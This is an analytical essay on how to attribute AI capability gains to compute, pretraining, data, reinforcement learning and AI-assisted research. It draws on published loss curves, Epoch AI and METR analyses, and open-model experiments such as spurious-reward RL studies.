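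The revised figures are a guess that fits the disclosure, and Anthropic has not confirmed them. It gave only a ceiling for most models, so outsiders can't calculate how far off their earlier estimates were. If the Mythos models are among the exceptions, as Nesov suggests they may be, the price-based inference about Mythos Preview could be roughly right. The disclosure doesn't contradict Epoch AI's database on the main 2026 models, because the database lists no compute for Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. But Epoch AI had extrapolated that around 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and fewer of those can now be Claude models than many people would have assumed.

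McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. If it does, anyone who estimates Claude's compute by comparing its abilities with those of other companies' models will get too high a figure, and will then attribute gains to compute that came from better methods.

In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of success. If that holds, an outsider who overestimates compute fivefold will overstate its effect by 0.79 × log₁₀(5), or about 0.55. That is enough to move a score from 70% to 80%, so ten percentage points that came from better data or training would appear to come from compute.

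Epoch AI's labels translate into scores in the same way. If the central estimate of a model's compute predicts a score of 70%, the uncertainty in compute alone gives these ranges:

| Label | 90% range for compute | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | factor of 3 either way | 62–77% |
| **Likely** | factor of 10 either way | 51–84% |
| **Speculative** | factor of 31 either way | 42–88% |

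Many of the gains that people want to explain are smaller than the ranges in the last two rows. But attribution depends on the ratio between two models' compute, which can be more accurate than either estimate. If an outsider overestimates the compute of two successive Claude models fourfold for the same reason, the errors cancel in the ratio. If the outsider compares a Claude model with an open model whose compute is public, the ratio keeps the full fourfold error, which carries over into the explanation of the gain.

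## Comparing models that share a base, and explaining sudden changes in a trend

Outsiders usually have to guess which closed models share a base. In late 2026, two companies made this easier by publishing the pretraining loss of successive generations of their models, which shows how much the base models had improved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released its figures on 22 November, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's on 4 December.

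### Two curves on different scales

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, explains that they use this code because they know it has never been public, so a model can't have memorised it from the web.

On this sample, GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has 0.761. If the unit is the natural logarithm per token, as Raschka explains it, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 40% to 47%. Loss also measures compression, because better prediction allows the same text to be stored in less space. GPT-4o would compress this code to about 1.30 bits per token and Astra to about 1.10, making Astra's copy 16% smaller. Pachocki argues that most other techniques in modern AI only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor.

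Claude's losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. These numbers are far lower than OpenAI's, but they don't show that Claude is the better predictor. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Units alone could produce a gap of this size. A token contains three or four characters on average, so loss averaged over characters is a third or a quarter of the same loss averaged over tokens.

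Comparisons within one company are safer but not automatic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The correction is simple:

**loss per character = loss per token × tokens / characters**

If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has the same total loss over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.86 to 0.905. Without a correction, the tokenizer change could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It can't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which use the same tokenizer.

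The training data also matters, because a model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily being better at anything else. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used benchmark scores instead of loss to compare models trained on different corpora.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

Kaplan compared the losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. 机器之心 gives the figures for seven older models. The last column of this table adds Epoch AI's own public scores and their uncertainty ranges.

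| Model | Loss | AECI | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (118–131) |
| **o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (140–144) |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (144–149) |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131–139) |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| **Claude 3.6 Sonnet** | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129–139) |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138–143) |

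Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no range because Epoch AI fixes its score at 130 to anchor the scale.

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although its base model predicts code almost exactly as well. For a sense of scale, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to RL. The three Claude models cover 10.5 points with no change in loss at all. Most of these gains must have come after pretraining.

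Anthropic's index could in principle score some models too high, but Epoch AI's scores are within about 2 points of it throughout. Epoch AI's score ranges for GPT-4o and o1 are far apart, so that gain is real. The step from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 is only 2.9 points on Anthropic's index, so it could be measurement error.

GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, but it scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o and its loss is 0.028 lower. GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5 are three of the four models needed to compare better pretraining with the step from GPT-4o to o3. The missing fourth would combine GPT-4.5's base with o3's RL and long reasoning. It would score 159 if the two gains added up, more if RL works better on a stronger base, and less if both mostly help with the same tasks. GPT-5.5 is the nearest later candidate, since Mowshowitz notes that its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's, but a year of other changes in post-training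 separates it from o3.

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

The 2026 Claude models allow a few more comparisons:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5** | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| **Fable 5.1** | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| **Opus 5.5** | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| **Internal model, August** | 0.238 | 175.8 |
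| **Fable 5.2** | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| **Internal model, September** | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| **Internal model, November** | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From the top to the bottom of this table, loss falls by 0.025 and the score rises by 16.4 points. At that average rate, the 0.002 fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would add about 1.3 points, but the score rose by 4.7. Most of that gain probably came after pretraining, therefore. Mythos Preview also has a loss of 0.250, so Anthropic's base model barely changed between April's release and Fable 5.1.

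The internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower. Anthropic may have tested it partway through post-training, though a difference that small could also be noise.

### What equal loss leaves open

Equal loss does not prove that two models share a base. Separate pretraining runs with similar data and compute should end with similar losses, and three decimal places are not enough to tell the runs apart. An outsider who wants to show that o1 was built on GPT-4o's base still needs other evidence, such as shared wrong answers about rare facts. The distinction may not matter much for attribution, because if a second run produced an equally good base, pretraining still contributed little to the gain.

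A more serious problem is that the loss is measured on only one kind of text. A developer could add a large amount of mathematics, long documents or another language near the end of pretraining and barely change how well the model predicts OpenAI's code. The loss would not reflect what the model learned from that data, so the comparison would wrongly credit post-training with any resulting gain.

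The comparison also can't separate the effects of changes made after pretraining. o1 differs from GPT-4o in its RL and in how long it reasons before answering, and OpenAI changed both at once. Epoch AI points out that the same problem applies across the field, since heavier RL, more test-time compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another.

Outsiders can go a little further with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can turn its extended reasoning off. Comparing it in that mode with Claude 3.6 shows what the new training added without the extra test-time compute. Turning the reasoning on then shows what the extra compute adds to the newly trained model. The fourth combination, Claude 3.6 with equally long reasoning, isn't a fair test because that model had never learned to use it.

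When the developer documents a model's base, outsiders don't need to infer it from loss. But comparing two models that share a base shows what a training technique adds only if one of them was trained without it. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as its ordinary chat model, V3. R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's index and the March 2025 version of V3 scores 136.5, a gap of only 2.8 points, and the ranges overlap. DeepSeek had already used techniques from R1 to improve that version of V3, so the gap is not a good estimate of what RL for reasoning adds.

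### A wider check on open models

Seven models from two companies are not many. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, ran a similar comparison on 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Because anyone can download these models' bases, Ivanov measured their losses directly, on text newer than any of the models and in a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer. The analysis then fitted

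**ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date**

Here c is how fast scores rise among models whose bases predict text equally well, meaning they have the same loss. It was estimated at 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so scores rose about 52% as fast at a fixed loss as they did overall (95% range 35 to 75%).

This suggests that half of the progress came from things the loss doesn't measure. Those include post-training methods such as RL and distillation, but also longer reasoning at test time and pretraining data that helps on benchmarks without improving general prediction. Nineteen models are also a small sample. Fitting only one company's models could change the estimate a good deal, though 52% stayed inside the error bars of every variant Ivanov tried.

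The share was evidently higher at OpenAI for a long time. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining in OpenAI's curve between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If so, nearly all of the progress in those years, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, would have come from post-training and reasoning. Ivanov also doubts that the 52% applies to the leading closed models.

### The bend in OpenAI's curve

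OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted the trend with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra took two and a half years, but would have taken six and a half at the old rate.

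The fit relies on losses OpenAI published for only 13 models, most of them from before the bend, and two joined lines will always fit the data at least as closely as one. According to 机器之心, METR puts the speed-up at 4 to 10 times. The change is still far too large to be explained by where the bend is placed.

Cotra and colleagues left one unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, so it can be used as a rough check. Its loss in November was 0.732, which is 0.029 below Astra's, or about ten weeks of progress at the new rate and sixteen months at the old one. The chart plots released models at their release dates, some time after training ended, so an internal model should appear somewhat ahead of the line. Its position fits the steeper trend and doesn't suggest a further speed-up.

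Some people doubt that the base models improved as much as the curve suggests. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that its shape might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. Ord has also objected that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they would do better on a sample of code even if their general ability had not improved. Ivanov tested a version of this objection on the open models by measuring loss on web text instead of code. The result hardly changed, which counts against the objection, but only for open models up to July.

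Another possible artefact arises if OpenAI's sample includes code that its own models wrote. Newer models may predict that code well because it resembles what they would write. A sample taken before 2023 would rule this out.

The rise in scores sped up far less than the fall in loss. OpenAI's models gained about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scored 152 in December 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's version eleven months later, a rate of about 27 points a year. This comparison mixes two versions of the index, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests scores rose a little under twice as fast as before, rather than seven times as fast.

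Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough size for the mismatch. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would have added about 56 points a year from pretraining alone, twice the actual rise. Better post-training in GPT-4.5 may explain part of the mismatch, since pretraining would then have contributed fewer than 10 of those points. GPT-4o's score is also very uncertain. But we would expect this mismatch if OpenAI's new base models had improved more at code than at other things, so Ord's second objection may still explain part of the bend.

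### Two years of research released at once

If most of the bend is real, something at OpenAI changed. AI tools that speed up research are one candidate, and the timing is suggestive, because coding agents had improved a great deal by early 2026. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong writer gw offers a less exciting explanation and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out:

1. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, a story that gw treats as common knowledge.
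2. Its researchers went on finding improvements in the meantime, but no large new base model made use of them.
3. In about March 2026 OpenAI had a model with the codename Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together.
4. Five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to use its spare compute for one or more bigger runs, possibly overlapping.

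On this account, ordinary human research and delayed scaling are enough to produce the bend. gw does not claim this explanation is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

OpenAI's numbers give this account some support. GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025. GPT-5.2 came out ten months later with a loss close to GPT-4's, and OpenAI didn't return to about GPT-4.5's level until GPT-5.5. For most of a year, OpenAI was releasing models with weaker bases than one it had already built. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached before.

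The estimated speed-up also depends on the period over which the improvement is averaged. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year, which is 2.6 times the rate before 2026. If research accumulated during the delay and was released all at once, this average is a better guide to the pace of research than the slope after February. It is still a speed-up, but an increase in training compute might explain it.

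gw's account has a weakness of its own, which is that it could fit almost any bend. Two years of unused improvements could produce a small jump or a very large one, and the account doesn't predict which. Nor does it exclude AI help. Some of the accumulated research probably came from people who were using coding tools, at least towards the end.

Anthropic's loss curve also steepens, though less than OpenAI's. Its loss fell by about 0.017 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the internal model of November, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year, or 2.5 times as fast. Comparing a released model with an unreleased one exaggerates the later rate, so the real factor is probably smaller. These ratios have no units, so it is reasonable to compare them across companies, although the same improvement could still affect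 the loss on each company's test data differently. A backlog peculiar to OpenAI would produce a factor of 7 there and 2.5 or less at Anthropic, whereas AI research tools of similar quality at both companies would not obviously do so.

### Did each company speed up once?

Scores had already begun rising faster before 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the previous two, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The usual explanation is RL for reasoning, and the equal losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 support it, because they show that OpenAI's scores rose while its base models stayed the same. But the dates fit only loosely, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's breakpoint and a month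 before METR's.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, looks at each company separately and finds that the 2024 speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's. It put OpenAI in the lead for a while, so the trend of the best models nearly matched the trend of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and its models then took the lead.

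A rough check with Epoch AI's public scores, using only the first and last model of each period, gives the same pattern:

| Company | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 4.5 |
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | 15.0 |
| **Anthropic** | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 |
| **Anthropic** | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.9 |

OpenAI's rate more than tripled here, compared with nostalgebraist's factor of two. But GPT-3.5's range is 104 to 122, so the early rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Anthropic's rate hardly changed around mid-2024.

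Many people attribute Anthropic's later speed-up to AI coding agents helping its researchers. nostalgebraist points out that nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. If RL for reasoning doubled OpenAI's pace without help from agents, it could have doubled Anthropic's too, a year or so later. Also, if coding agents had doubled a pace that RL had already doubled, the pace of the best models should have doubled twice, but it has not, and each company has doubled its own pace only once.

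This removes one of the main reasons for crediting coding agents, which was the lack of another explanation for a doubling. The agents may still have contributed, and the late-RL explanation has two difficulties. First, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025, with a gain of 7.6 points over Claude 3.6 at the same loss, so nostalgebraist has to suppose that Anthropic began RL on a very large scale only later. Second, Anthropic's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before. RL can't lower that loss because it happens after the loss is measured, so something else was improving Anthropic's base models.

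OpenAI doesn't fit well with the idea of one speed-up per company, since its rate seems to have risen a second time, from about 15 points a year to about 27 in 2026. The coding-agent explanation would predict this second rise, but so would gw's account, because better base models should raise scores regardless of how the models were produced.

### How much of Anthropic's speed-up to credit to AI

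METR investigated Anthropic's speed-up from inside the company. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders have therefore been reanalyzing the remaining evidence.

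Tadepalli argues that research compute deserves part of the credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and if AI tools help them to produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. In a model that Tadepalli takes from Ryan Greenblatt,

**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Suppose AI tools double effective labour. If research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If research compute also doubles, the rate of progress doubles. By allowing for growth in research compute, Tadepalli lowers the estimate of AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

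Whether that separation is right depends on what Anthropic would have done without AI tools. If it would have bought the same compute anyway, the compute is a separate cause. If it bought the compute because the tools had made it more useful, then without the tools it would not have bought the compute either, and the whole doubling is an effect of AI. Tadepalli's reasoning about incentives seems to fit the second case. But separating the two still makes sense for a regulator who can restrict compute but not tools.

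dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's graph of AECI scores to see how much depends on the shape of the line. METR's trend after the change rises by about 29 points a year. If Mythos Preview instead brought a one-off jump, perhaps from a larger model, the slope afterwards is only 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new line ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to benefit from the model, gives 1.69. METR rejected the idea that there was only a jump, but a jump followed by a milder acceleration fits the points well too. With so few models, a large jump and a steep slope can stand in for each other.

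METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay still finds it hard to explain the results without a jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, which came after it. The Opus models then improved at nearly 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos models, and they can't keep that up for long without overtaking Mythos. dprkay suggests that Anthropic was distilling Mythos into Opus, which would make the smaller models improve faster only until they caught up.

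Hiring is another possible cause. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted, one called it the biggest factor and another called it one of the two biggest. A third favored a cause unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. dprkay also acknowledges that the whole pattern could be noise, given how wide the error bars are.

We can test the claim about AI help by looking at a second company with comparable tools. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a similar effect. OpenAI's report on its own research showed that use of coding tools and tokens had risen about 900% since July, with a similar trend in lines of code per contributor, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If experiments limit progress, the extra code may have added little.

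Counting experiments can miss the effect of better tools, which might help researchers choose better experiments instead of running more. The dates are stronger evidence, because the surge in tool use that Grendel1209 describes started in July and so can't have caused the February bend in OpenAI's loss curve. Weaker tools were already in use before then, though, and the surge may have helped with the latest models. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. He would be unlikely to forecast this if he thought such a burst had already produced the 2026 curve.

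### Observations that would separate the explanations

Raschka wished for OpenAI's plot with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That one change would test delayed scaling directly. If OpenAI simply trained bigger models, the new losses should continue the old line against compute. If its methods improved, the new models should lie below that line. Measuring loss on other kinds of text, and waiting for the next few models, would help with the rest:

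| Main cause of the 2026 bend | Loss against training compute | Loss on text other than code | Next few base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More code in the training data** | Below the old line | Much smaller fall | Slower, once the mix stops changing |
| **Delayed scaling** | On the old line | Similar fall | Slower, once the spare compute is in use |
| **Accumulated human research** | Below the old line | Similar fall | Slower, once the backlog is used up |
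| **AI help with research** | Below the old line | Similar fall | As fast or faster |

Accumulated research and AI help differ only in the last column, so an outsider who relies on these observations has to wait. Even a continued fast fall would not distinguish the two explanations if OpenAI also kept increasing its compute. OpenAI could answer sooner by dating the methods that went into Spud and GPT-6.2. If most of them had worked in small experiments by the end of 2024, before coding agents were very useful, gw is right about where they came from.

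For Anthropic, the most useful comparison would be between two models whose bases have equal loss, one from before late 2025 and one from after. If large-scale RL caused the speed-up, as nostalgebraist suspects, most of the rise in scores should appear between models with equal base loss. If most of it appears only between models whose base loss also fell, large-scale RL can't be the main cause, and research compute, hiring and AI help remain candidates. To separate those three, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic's research staff and its compute for experiments grew from month to month.

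## Using controlled experiments on open models

Anyone with enough chips can retrain an open model with one ingredient removed, which outsiders can't do with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Such an experiment gives a typical size for the effect of one kind of change, and therefore a rough limit on how much of a gain that change could explain. It doesn't reveal what a company changed.

Suppose a closed model's score on MMLU-Pro rises from 70% to 80%. At the rate Mertens and colleagues found, this gain is worth about 4.8 times the training compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured what some well-known design changes are worth, using a transformer with 3.6 million parameters:

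| Change | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Newer learning-rate schedule (how the size of the training steps changes over time) | under 1.05 |
| Newer activation function (a simple calculation inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| Newer position encoding (how the model registers word order) | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each part of a layer instead of after | 1.87 |

None of these is close to 4.8, and all four multiplied come to only about 3.3. The real combined gain would probably be smaller, because the effects of such changes overlapped heavily when Gundlach and colleagues swapped several at once. Anyone who credits such a change with the whole ten points needs to explain why it did more for this model. The company may have invented something better than the published methods, or the effect may grow with scale.

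### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that separates the effect of data from the effect of the rest of pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an open model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public text corpus, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. A recipe here means the architecture, the rule for updating the parameters, and settings such as the learning rate. Because they trained the models themselves, they could pair any year's recipe with any year's data.

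The experiments used five training budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, with a search at each budget for the best split between model size and amount of training text. All the models had the same tokenizer and maximum input length. Each was scored on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data. On a log scale, where independent gains add, data accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

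They also trained all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, once each, and fitted

**score = average + effect of recipe + effect of corpus**

This explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes both interactions and random variation between runs, so Patel and Han concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent.

Their compute figures suggest that the gains from recipe and corpus overlap more than that. When both advanced together, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. If the separate gains were independent, they would have multiplied to 44. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 recipe and corpus, the 2025 recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25 once the 2025 data is in place. The two findings are compatible, because a fit to 49 combinations can describe the broad pattern well and still be inaccurate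 for the newest recipe with the newest data, which is the combination a company's new model uses.

The factor of 12 also depends on which tests are used. Models trained on the Pile, which mixes web text with patents, court opinions, medical papers and code, scored much lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think these sources help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The GPT-NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, although it had a lower loss on a separate corpus. Programming tests would probably have ranked the corpora and the recipes differently.

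A frontier model may use ten million times as much compute as their largest run, and Patel and Han give several reasons why the balance could be different there:

- Much research on model design makes large runs possible instead of making small ones efficient. It prevents training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which matters little at 10^19 FLOP.
- Some design changes help only with long inputs or at large scale.
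- A small model has little capacity, so poor text costs it a lot. A large model has room for some junk.
- Strict filtering leaves less text, and a large model would have to read it dozens of times. A bigger corpus of lower average quality then works better.

All four would reduce data's share of the gains at the frontier. But most of the experiment's corpora are different selections from the same web crawl. The experiment didn't test the data that companies buy, pay experts to write or generate with other models.

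Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, up to a thousand times Patel and Han's largest compute budget. The researchers who ran the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset, but most of the commonly used datasets were within a factor of three of each other. An outsider who knows only that a company improved its web filtering should therefore hesitate to assume a factor of 12.

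### Gains that grow with scale

The best-measured example of a gain that grows is the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM. In a revised version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues put it at 7.9 at about 10^15 FLOP and 29 at about 3 × 10^16, up from 6.3 and 26. For each architecture, they fitted

**loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)**

C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is an estimate of the unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. The exponent α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^0.39, where 0.39 is 0.093/0.067 − 1, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

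The two measurements are about 1.5 orders of magnitude apart in compute. Extending the line another 6.5 orders of magnitude, to 10^23 FLOP, gives the transformer a nearly 10,000-fold advantage. Changing the LSTM's slope so that the gap between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger changes the estimate to about 1,600 or over 90,000. Nobody is likely to check the estimate, because an LSTM would need around 10^27 FLOP to match the transformer.

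Scaling exponents that look the same in small experiments can still differ enough to matter at larger scales. A transformer with several older components has an exponent of 0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues reasonably treat as nearly identical to the modern design's 0.093. But taken at face value, that difference would multiply the modern design's advantage by 2.8 between 10^16 and 10^26 FLOP. Finding no dependence on scale in a small experiment therefore shows only that any dependence is too weak to detect over the range tested.

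These figures can't be combined with Patel and Han's. Fogelson, a co-author, pointed out in a forum comment that the paper measures efficiency by loss, not benchmark scores, and that it does not claim better data must account for the progress its experiments leave unexplained.

### Reinforcement learning or a stronger teacher

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually simple post-training comparison, in which it applied RL directly to the V3 base model without first fine-tuning it on examples. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 71.0% on the AIME 2024 maths exam, up from 15.6%. A majority vote over repeated answers raised that to 86.7%, so extra test-time compute added almost 16 points with no further training.

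The finished R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek had added fine-tuning on examples and further RL to make the output readable, and found that encouraging the model to stick to one language slightly lowered its scores. A released model's scores can therefore understate what a training method can achieve.

DeepSeek then used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reports that these distilled models beat the smaller models it trained directly with RL. So when a company's small model suddenly improves, distillation from its large one is at least as plausible an explanation as better RL on the small one. However, a better RL method might have narrowed the gap between DeepSeek's distilled and RL-trained models.

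The six students are also poorly suited to studying the effect of size, because they began as different kinds of model, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students began as Qwen2.5-Math, which is specialised for mathematics, while the 14- and 32-billion ones began as the general Qwen2.5. The 70-billion student began as a Llama model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The 7- and 14-billion students, for example, differ in both size and type of base model.

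### A placebo for reinforcement learning

In a drug trial, some patients take a pill with no active ingredient, because people may improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran a similar test on RL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times on the same problems and changed only what earned a reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
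|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding a Qwen model's answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. If someone reports that a new RL method raised this model's score by 20 points, the method may therefore have contributed nothing. Spurious rewards like these mostly had no effect on Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse. Even for Qwen, they changed the score on AIME 2025, an exam newer than the models, by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

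It is not obvious how a model could learn anything from rewards assigned by coin toss. In GRPO, the RL method used in the experiment, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. When the rewards are random, these changes cancel out on average.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can rise in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Training with random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often.

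Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code to solve problems, even though it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% after training on spurious rewards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and the rest 28.0%, for an overall score of 49.4%. If every answer had used code with the same success rate, the score would have been 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Training on coin-toss rewards added 21.4 points, so a switch to code can explain at most about half of that gain unless the code answers also improved. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model, which almost never writes code, on two kinds of logic puzzle.

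*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes Qwen's gains from random rewards to contamination instead, since this training might only make it easier for the model to retrieve answers it had already seen. To test this, the researchers repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement.

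That is good evidence, but the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in type. A model that is good at competition problems may be weak at long sums, and that weakness might be why random rewards fail. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the models' internals and reports a switch from reasoning to memorised shortcuts. However, its tests treated any question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes much of the conclusion.

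Chen, Li and colleagues disagree with both accounts in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and scores often improved when they switched it off. They also trained a distilled Llama model on random rewards without clipping. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down.

This rules out an effect peculiar to Qwen but not contamination, because the Llama student's base model and its teacher both showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500. A smaller Qwen-Math model that may also have been trained on the test gained much less, so contamination alone does not seem to be enough to produce the gain.

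Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for the coin to reward. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, random rewards destroy, on average, this much of the useful signal:

**expected loss = n(G − n) / G**

But this equals the size of the signal that correct rewards would have given, for any n. A strong model loses less because it had less to learn from the group. The formula helps explain why training a strong model on random rewards is steadier, but not why its score goes up.

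*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. These papers agree that the same RL can have very different effects on different starting models, and this matters more for attribution than the disputed mechanism does.

### The same training at different stages

Researchers can test that dependence directly on a fully open model, because its developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, applied identical RL to checkpoints of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, so the architecture and size stayed the same. They tested the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, so it could not have memorised the answers.

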